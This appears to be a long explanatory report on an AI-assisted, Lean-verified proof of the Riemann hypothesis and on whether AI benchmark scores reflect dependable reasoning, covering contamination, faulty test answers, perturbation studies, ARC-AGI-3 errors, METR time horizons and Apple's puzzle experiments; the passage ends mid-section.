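Alpöge released 17 million lines of code instead of a conventional paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small program called the kernel checks the proof using only basic logical axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

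Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*". In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean would still accept it as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it could pass. A mistake that turns a famous problem into an easy one is more dangerous, because a model could then prove the easy version.

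In OpenAI's October release, about 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. Three papers without Lean code have been withdrawn over a sign error.

The Riemann proof received much more scrutiny. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that statement well before the proof existed, so nobody could have tailored it to fit the proof. The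 volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent comparison programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

Dozens of people also compiled the library without errors. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof, so a bug in one of them is unlikely to have let a false step through. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result, provided standard set theory is sound.

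Sutherland kept a public log of the checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so they depend on no extra unproved assumptions. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some extra checks were still running on 22 November, including another pass over the full export with Lean's own kernel, but that the finished ones had found no errors. The verified results include the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta, but not for all the wider families that interest number theorists.

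The proof could now be wrong only through an extraordinary coincidence of bugs. But checking it in Lean does not show why the hypothesis is true. In Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said he did not yet understand the proof and still had "to do the work". By December no journal had published a complete human-readable account. Datta reports that one team has compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of its original length. This suggests that much of the original code was redundant and gives some hope that people will be able to follow the argument.

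### How Alpöge divides the credit

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, published in the newsletter thezvi, quotes from the note that Alpöge posted with the code. His starting point was a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, which proves a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have by building a polynomial in which every solution is a repeated root. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots, counting repeats, so if every solution counts *m* times, there are at most *d*/*m* solutions.

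Mathematicians find repeated roots by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge writes that, at his direction, he and Claude combined two ideas, one of them already new, in a simplified version of the problem. He then guided the work to the whole-number case, where a chain of "theta lifts", which transform one highly symmetric function into another, could take the place of the repeated roots. For a weighted count of primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or 1,000 for a count up to one million. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

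He also admits he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. In a footnote that Hindustan Times quotes, he writes that his description of them draws on a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

Alpöge, who had prepared for this problem for years, steered Claude's work. He has not disclosed his prompts or computing budget, so outsiders can't tell exactly who did what, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out. He also published the day after his employer, Anthropic, debuted on the stock market. Readers can accept the Lean check without trusting Anthropic, but they have to take Alpöge's word for how much Claude contributed.

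### The prize and the rival proof

The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, stand for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute has not decided whether an AI-assisted proof could earn Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

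Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked for almost 12 years without AI on an even more general version of the hypothesis. Masullo had planned to work on it for another year. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, said they released the draft early because staying silent would reinforce the belief that human creativity requires AI.

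Masullo's manuscript is not yet a proof. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that within about eight hours several people had pointed out problems they found with the help of AI models. On page 522 Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. His strategy may still work, but readers can't judge that until he writes out this step.

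### What people had expected

Few people expected a proof in 2026. As recently as July, forecasts on the site Metaculus put it in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they put it in 2035. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said 35 days before the announcement that the problem needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested "maybe 2050". According to Understanding AI, superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

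The superforecasters' 10% estimate could have been reasonable even though the event happened. Tao's remark is harder to defend because he said what was missing, and a model available within weeks turned out to be enough, at least with an expert directing it.

In March, Tao said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Early reviewers say the proof adapts methods from the Weil conjectures, which include the simpler setting where Stepanov worked, to the whole numbers. That sounds like a new connection, but mathematicians need to understand the argument better before they can say how new it is.

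### Reasoning or a special case?

The proofs refute the claim that language models can only retrieve or recombine memorised solutions, because Claude had no finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis to memorise. A sceptic can still argue that Claude combined known techniques in a new way. That may be true, but human mathematicians do much the same, and Tao had counted a new connection as one of the two ways to solve the problem.

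The first reason for caution is that mathematics is easy to check. In August, Claude could work through 650 failed ideas because a dependable test of the final proof would expose a mistake. Reliable checking also helps developers train models, and most other work has no comparable check.

Announcements also favour successes. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten long-stalled problems, each for under $2,000 of computing. Willison (2026) observed that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. The October release gives a better idea of the success rate. If each of the 372 families answers one question, the model produced a publishable result on about 9% of the 4,000 problems it tried. The real rate may be higher, because OpenAI left out results it considered minor.

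FrontierMath Erdős, a test by Epoch AI, reduces this selection effect by giving models a fixed budget for open problems from Paul Erdős's collection. Most of the problems stayed unsolved. This shows that models can't yet solve open problems on demand, but it doesn't show that they reason below human level, since human mathematicians hadn't solved these problems either.

Human direction seriously limits what the Riemann proof shows about Claude alone. It matters less for August's result on the zeta function, where the staff contributed almost no mathematics. Also in August, Claude began translating a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely on its own for eleven days and that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. This work shows sustained reasoning, but not mathematical discovery.

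We don't yet know whether the skill carries over to other work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because a mathematician can discard 650 failed ideas and keep the one that works, but a couple can't test wedding plans that way.

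## Do high scores show dependable reasoning?

A model that fails 650 times can still be very useful to a mathematician, because checking the proof exposes the failures. Someone who asks a model to read a medicine label gets one answer and has no proof checker, so she needs to know how often the model gets that kind of question right. People often treat a benchmark score as an estimate of this.

A test score can be a poor estimate of a model's reasoning ability. The test questions may have appeared in the model's training data, the answer key may contain mistakes, or success on the test may be only weakly related to success elsewhere. A score is also an average, so even a very high one can hide odd failures on easy questions.

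### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025), a critique of benchmarks, gathers evidence that it was common in older models. One study it cites found that GPT-4 could reconstruct parts of five out of seven public datasets from memory. On SciEval, a science test that can generate new questions, GPT-4 got 65% on the published physics questions and 26% on new ones. The new questions may also have been harder, which could explain some of the gap.

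Deleting exact copies of test questions from the training data doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can also learn a test's format and its usual types of question. Fodor cites an estimate that this familiarity raised the GPT-3 family's scores by about 20 percentage points. He compares it to coaching for IQ tests, which raises people's scores but makes those scores worse at predicting how they will do on anything else. Developers also choose training data and model designs partly to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes a model's score less informative even if the model has never seen any of the questions.

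Test-makers have responded by keeping questions secret. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes a private set of questions for periodically checking whether models have become too well adapted to the public ones. Secrecy has limits, because commercial models usually run on their developers' computers and testers must send the questions there.

Contamination remains a serious objection to high scores on old public tests such as GSM8K and MMLU. Their questions have been online for years, so models may have seen them in training. Open problems are a better defence against this, since they have no known answers to leak.

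### Questions with faulty answers

In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automatic tests check each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

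These two faults push scores in opposite directions. A model that fixes the bug in its own way may fail a faulty test, while a model that has memorized the published fix can pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory more than better programming. The audit also had little chance of finding tests that accept wrong solutions, because OpenAI looked at problems that models tended to fail.

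Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key is unlikely to have raised any model's score, because the answers are so specific that a model would rarely match a wrong one by chance. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% also came after the corrections.

Scale AI reports that the organisers cut Humanity's Last Exam from 2,700 questions to 2,500 when they removed errors that the public had found and questions that a web search could answer. To find the searchable questions, they looked for ones that a model got right with search tools and wrong without them, then checked each by hand. The models' scores barely changed after the cuts, but this is only mildly reassuring because the scores were low and had little room to fall.

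Faulty questions are mostly a reason to distrust low scores and plateaus, especially where experts disagree about the right answer. Fodor cites an analysis that found that 30% of Google's emotion dataset was mislabelled, and a proof checker can't determine the correct labels.

### Does a high score predict anything else?

Fodor's main argument would hold even if every test were secret and free of errors. People use scores to predict how well a model will do at other tasks, but he says test-makers rarely provide evidence that the scores predict this. Like Chollet, he points out that a machine can do a task well without the general ability a person would need for it. He also cites interviews with 19 policy analysts, researchers and industry professionals who had used benchmarks in their work. Most doubted that the scores had much to do with real tasks.

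One of Fodor's examples is GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Experts did four times as well as non-experts on its hardest questions and twice as well on the easier ones. The models he discusses scored about the same on both sets. He infers that they were answering differently from people, perhaps by using superficial shortcuts. It is reasonable to infer that they answered differently, but the case for shortcuts is weaker. A question can be hard for people only because it depends on an obscure fact, and a model trained on most of the scientific literature may have learned that fact.

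Scores on some tests also depend on things other than the skill being tested. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning assignments, let people and models submit trial solutions and see their scores. The models could try many slight variations in the time a person took to try a few, so they gained more from trial and error.

In February 2025, when OpenAI's o3 was the newest model he could discuss, Fodor called it "an entirely open question" whether models need the same insight as people to solve FrontierMath problems, especially since the test checks only a final answer. Scores on FrontierMath then rose, and models began to produce new proofs in which people or programs could check every step. Within mathematics, the scores turned out to be a fairly good guide to what the models could do.

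That reply doesn't apply to other subjects. A mathematics test can be a good predictor of how well a model does mathematical research and still be no guide to how it will handle a patient's letter at a hospital. To answer Fodor in those other subjects, researchers would have to measure how models perform in actual work and compare the results with their test scores.

### Changing the question but not the logic

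A simpler check is the perturbation test, in which researchers change the names, numbers or wording of a problem but keep its logic, and see whether the model's score falls. These changes shouldn't matter, since someone who can work out the price of six apples can also work out the price of seven pears.

The best-known early example is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues. They changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, which lowered accuracy by 1 to 9 percentage points depending on the model. Accuracy fell by up to 65 points when they added a detail that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as last year's prices in a question about this year's bill. The drop was 17 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

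Fodor cites other studies that found similar weaknesses in models from that period. In one, reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed accuracy by up to 25 points. In another, ChatGPT changed 20–40% of its answers when the questions were reworded slightly. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) calls this a robustness failure, meaning that a model seems to perform adequately but its performance is unstable. The paper distinguishes this from inability, where a model fails the task however it is presented.

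People are sensitive to wording too. Pupils learn from school exams that the numbers in a question are usually needed, so an irrelevant one might mislead them as well. Without a human control group, it is hard to say how much of the 65-point drop is peculiar to models. Changing only names and numbers also lowered scores fairly little, which suggests that the models had partly adapted to the original questions but that most of their skill carried over to the changed ones.

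Much of this evidence comes from older models. Song and colleagues' survey appeared in 2026, but many of its examples come from models such as GPT-4 and o1-mini. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* mentions a medical study in which two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, failed on slightly reworded questions. Google DeepMind ran the most informative test of this kind for the models of late 2026.

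### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 24 November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, in order.

The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Images appear in 79 of the families, and the other 57 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The models could not search the web or run code. DeepMind has published 112 of the prompts and kept the other 432 private to limit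 contamination.

A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers. Kelly and colleagues compare this with a much easier standard, solving the family at least once in four attempts. They call the difference between the two the Family Reliability Gap.

On a single attempt, the top five models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly. All five reached 100% on the easier standard for families of prompts, but when every answer in a family had to be right, they passed only 85.8% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most, at 92.4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%. Across models, the gap between the two standards ranged from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 points.

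These results partly support Fodor. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, yet it falls outside the top five on these much simpler questions. GPT-6.2 Astra does well on both, so the tests are somewhat related, but a model's rank on one doesn't reliably predict its rank on the other.

A model can lose credit for a family because it gives different answers to the same prompt or because it can't solve one of the variations. The combined score doesn't distinguish between these causes, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from rewording alone, which *GSM-Symbolic* measured.

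### Sixteen right answers in a row

If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 61% chance (0.97^16) of giving 16 right answers in a row. The top five models averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, which would give it about a 70% chance if its errors were independent, but it passed 92.4% of families.

The models do better than this calculation predicts because their errors cluster. With an average of 85.8%, only about 14% of families contain a wrong answer in a typical set of 16. If 3% of all answers are wrong and those errors all fall in these families, about one in five answers there is wrong, or three or four out of 16.

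When a model's errors cluster in certain families of questions, how often a user sees errors depends on which families they ask about. Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer may help. This will correct most of the mistakes if the model gets each prompt in a family wrong about one time in five, but if it gets a particular prompt wrong nearly every time, the most common answer will be wrong too.

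Kelly and colleagues classify 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models as failures of visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounts for 31%, and miscounting objects for another 23%. Images appear in only 58% of the prompts, so even if every remaining error came from a text-only prompt, the error rate would be about twice as high on prompts with images.

Letting the models reason for longer reduced these visual errors much less than errors with text and symbols. A model that misreads the picture can reason correctly from the wrong information and still give a wrong answer. The exam is therefore weaker evidence of bad reasoning than its headline suggests, though someone who needs the mugs counted can still get the wrong number.

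Two of the selection rules also favour people in the comparison with models. DeepMind kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in four tries. At least three out of four human raters also had to answer it correctly, according to Faisal. Because the exam consists of easy questions that models were already known to get wrong, the failure rates don't measure how often models get easy questions wrong in general.

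Even so, the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the top five models. That figure can't be compared with the models' 85.8%, because the models had to be right 16 times. If the raters' errors were independent, they would be right 16 times in a row only about 21% of the time. People's errors surely cluster too, so the real figure would be higher, but we can't assume it is 100%. The exam shows that the best models still fail some questions that most people get right, but not that people are more dependable overall.

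### Three errors in the ARC-AGI-3 games

A score alone doesn't show why a model fails. ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, records every move, and many models write down their reasoning as they play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports findings from 160 runs by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

ARC Prize staff first wrote a correct strategy for each game. They used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, then checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning wasn't visible in the normal test, so they used separate runs that prompted it to describe its thinking more explicitly.

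The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn and dip a bucket to copy a picture shown in the corner of the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the action that rotated the bucket by its fourth step and the one that poured paint by its sixth, but it never worked out how to use them together to copy the picture.

Models also confused the games with ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. In other runs, models made the same mistake with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. They based a theory of the whole game on a slight visual resemblance, then wasted moves testing it.

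Models sometimes won a level while misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, believing that a click teleported its character. The game was really about matching shapes and pushing them, but the first level could be won without understanding this, so a score for that level would have counted as a success. On the second level the wrong theory failed, and Opus kept clicking on the targets anyway.

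The two models also failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and stick to it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but kept considering others and never acted on it.

OpenAI later blamed much of this kind of behaviour on the standard harness, which deletes a model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol also seemed slow and confused. The model scored 38.3% instead of 7.8% when its reasoning was kept and long histories were condensed, according to The Decoder.

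This is a good explanation for part of the failure but not all of it, since 38.3% was still far from the maximum. It may explain less about Opus 4.7, because The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the Claude models already had features that ARC Prize's test of the OpenAI model lacked.

Later models have improved a lot, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 70.3% on the standard harness. ARC Prize found that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, reduced the games to compact sets of rules and invented a shorthand for its notes. In a game with adjustable mechanisms, it recorded each one's length, where to click to change it, and the order in which to make the changes. It had built a working theory from local effects, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do.

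In a separate setup, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and moving enemies, and compare its predictions with what happened. Opus 4.7 had not checked its predictions this way when it won a level by luck. ARC Prize's human testers had no such tools, so these runs can't be compared with theirs.

ARC Prize's analysis focuses on what Astra did well and doesn't repeat the error study, so we don't know whether the levels Astra still fails on the standard harness involve the old mistakes or poor note-taking. Oddly, Astra scored 35.2% on that harness with reasoning turned off but only 17.5% on the "low" reasoning setting, before improving again at higher settings.

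### How long a task can a model finish?

Errors accumulate over the steps of a long task, but models catch some of their own mistakes, so it is better to measure success on whole tasks.

METR, the evaluation organisation, does this with its time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR timed skilled people on a range of software tasks and gave the same tasks to models. It then fitted a curve relating each model's success to the time people needed. If *t* is the human time, the model's chance of success is

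*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

*h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which *p* equals 0.8. A one-hour 50% horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, not that the model works for an hour.

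Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These imply a β of about 1, so its chance of success on a four-hour task would be 20%. On the same curve, it would succeed 98% of the time only on tasks of little more than a minute. METR's tasks can't confirm a figure that extreme, but the estimate shows how quickly the usable task length shrinks as the required reliability rises.

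The two horizons differ so much because the curve is fairly flat. Part of the gap would exist even if a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was about a quarter.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an even wider gap. METR's first estimate, in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, less than a tenth as long. The 50% figure was very uncertain, ranging from under 2 hours to more than 20 hours. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a much shorter 50% horizon but a slightly longer 80% one, at 32 minutes, so which model looks better depends on how often the user needs it to succeed.

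A flat curve also suggests that the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to its difficulty for a model. A model may do well on some tasks that take people five hours yet fail some that take half an hour. The errors in Humanity's First Exam cluster in a similar way, and in both cases it is hard to tell from the outside which tasks are prone to error.

Dependability is still improving. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that METR's 80% horizon doubles about every 4.2 months. If a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, later models should need two doublings, or eight to nine months, to do dependably what the current one does half the time. With a gap as wide as Opus 4.5's, it would take a little over a year.

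METR can't track this trend much further with its current tasks. In May 2026 it estimated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above that length unreliable. To measure the next models, METR needs longer tasks and must find skilled people willing to spend days on each.

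## Do models reason, or match patterns?

Most tests count right answers, so they can't distinguish a pupil who remembers that 12 times 12 is 144 from one who works it out. Many critics think language models are mostly like the first pupil, adapting solutions they learned from similar problems in their training text without working out what the new problem requires.

Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks can handle new problems that resemble their training data, but, as he writes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, "their generalizations tend to break down outside that distribution". Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about explanation in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*. In their view, a model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" because those words usually follow in its training text.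 They say a model that thinks "step by step" is imitating how people set out their reasoning. It can suggest that rain explains a wet lawn, but it doesn't check the suggestion against the world.

Training models to predict the next word doesn't settle whether they reason, because there are many ways to predict it. The best way to predict the answer to an unfamiliar sum, for example, is to learn to add. If models match patterns rather than work out what follows from the information given, they should do better on common kinds of problem than on rare ones of equal difficulty. When a new problem looks like a famous one, they should also tend to give the famous answer, even if it is wrong. The perturbation tests described earlier provide some evidence of pattern matching, mainly in older models.

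### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence comes from a team at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A third peg is spare.
- In Checker Jumping, two rows of coloured checkers swap places by sliding and jumping.
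- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all from early 2025. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move.

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as their reasoning versions or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored about zero. The reasoning models' chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near that size, although most were well below the length limit.

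Two further results matter more for the pattern-matching claim. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The team suggests that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model's training data contained few of them. Any solver with limited memory or effort will eventually fail as a puzzle grows, but only the pattern-matching view predicts that failure will depend on how familiar the puzzle is.

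### Knowing the method and writing out the moves

The Tower of Hanoi has a short solution. To move *n* discs, move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc to its destination, and then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1

which gives *M*(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1. Each extra disc roughly doubles the list of moves, while the method stays the same.

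The player doesn't even need to plan ahead. A prompt in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a rule for finding any move from its number. The place of the last 1 in the number's binary form, counted from the right, shows which disc to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, with its last 1 in the third place, so the third-smallest disc moves. Each disc goes round the pegs in a fixed direction. Someone who follows this rule only has to count and remember where the discs are, but must do so hundreds of times without a mistake.

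If a solver makes each move correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of a perfect list of moves for *n* discs is *p*^(2^*n* − 1). Adding a disc roughly squares that chance. The table also gives the estimated length of the list in tokens (words or parts of words), assuming ten tokens per move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Perfect list if 99.9% of moves are right | Perfect list if 99% are right |
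| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | practically 0% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0% | practically 0% |

The ten-token estimate comes from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to Apple that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He argued that the models ran into limits on output length. But the limit in Apple's tests was 64,000 tokens, enough for 12 discs, and most models failed with fewer than nine. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models ended their answers early rather than running out of tokens. In a separate replication, one model wrote that the pattern continued and it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

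Limits on answer length can't explain most of the failures. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight discs, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. Cutting an answer short to save space doesn't explain an illegal move at move 40. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed consistently from about eight discs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a further test in which no answer hit the token limit, which rules out truncation as the main cause there.

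Lawsen's other argument is better. He asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely. A model that can write this program has learned the method, even if it can't write out all 32,767 moves. It may have memorized the method, since, as Marcus points out, code for the puzzle is freely available on the web, but a student who memorizes the method from a textbook has learned it too.

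Apple's most striking result was that models did no better at the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt included the method for solving it. This is less surprising if they already knew the method. Shojaee and colleagues answer that providing the method didn't help with Checker Jumping either, which they think is less familiar to the models. The models' weakness seems to be in carrying out a long procedure exactly, which is a different part of reasoning from discovering a solution.

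Independent errors alone don't explain the models' sudden failure. Marcus puts Claude's accuracy at less than 80% with seven discs and almost zero with eight. If the first figure was close to 80%, a constant error rate per move would give about 64% with eight discs. *A model of errors in transformers* attributes the collapse to small random errors that build up, which could make accuracy fall faster. Shojaee and colleagues reject the related explanation that randomness in word choice causes the errors, because DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight discs when they removed it. Their test doesn't rule out small errors inside the network, which can lead to a wrong move even when word choice isn't random.

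Marcus admits that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. But he argues that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and that failure is less excusable in a machine with gigabytes of memory. That is a reasonable goal, but a higher standard than human level. Developers can also add reliability through the system they build around a model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system based on language models that completed a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million steps without a mistake, although single models mostly fail beyond five or six discs.

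### The impossible river crossings

Apple's River Crossing test had a clearer fault, because the original experiment included unsolvable puzzles and counted them as failures. When the boat seats three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple team later removed these cases, but maintains that its conclusion stands because the models mostly failed with three or more pairs.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river-crossing puzzles. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which takes nearly 200 crossings, and had little trouble with the small puzzles for two-seat boats. It did worst with five pairs and a three-seat boat. This makes sense because with four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this moves any number of pairs. With five pairs and three seats, very few sequences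 of crossings work.

For this model, difficulty depended on how many sequences of moves would work and hardly at all on length. We would expect this from a solver that searches for a solution, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues describe reasoning models as searching partly at random. A model could still have learned the four-seat routine from similar puzzles. But Gemini's success with small boats shows that the failures Apple found at three pairs were a weakness of the models it tested, not of reasoning models in general.

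### Riddles without the trick

The second prediction of the pattern-matching claim is easier to test with words. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the explanation is simply that Monday comes three days after Friday.

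They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each question ten times, and had 100 adults answer six questions each.

| Average accuracy | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Models and people had almost the same overall accuracy, 67.9% and 65.8%, but made opposite kinds of errors. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model looked for a clever reading that the question didn't need. People more often took the original riddles too literally.

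Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The models that remembered more of the riddles did better on the originals. A model that remembered a particular riddle well was more likely to solve it and less likely to solve the altered version. This pattern is good evidence that the models were often recalling answers, because a general weakness with puzzles would not produce it.

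The paper's conclusion that models "do not evaluate problem content" is too strong. The models used a clever reading for 82.7% of the original riddles but only 49.7% of the altered ones, so removing the trick did change many of their answers. The rate for people fell further, from 63.3% to 11.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, adapted to most of the altered questions.

The conditions also favoured people. Participants had no time limit, while all the models ran without extended reasoning and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Few participants knew the riddles, and the team excluded answers from those who did. A model trained on hundreds of copies of a riddle is more like a person who knows it by heart, and such a person might also blurt out "Friday is the horse". Testing people who knew the riddles well would show how much of the difference comes from familiarity.

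### When people make the same mistakes

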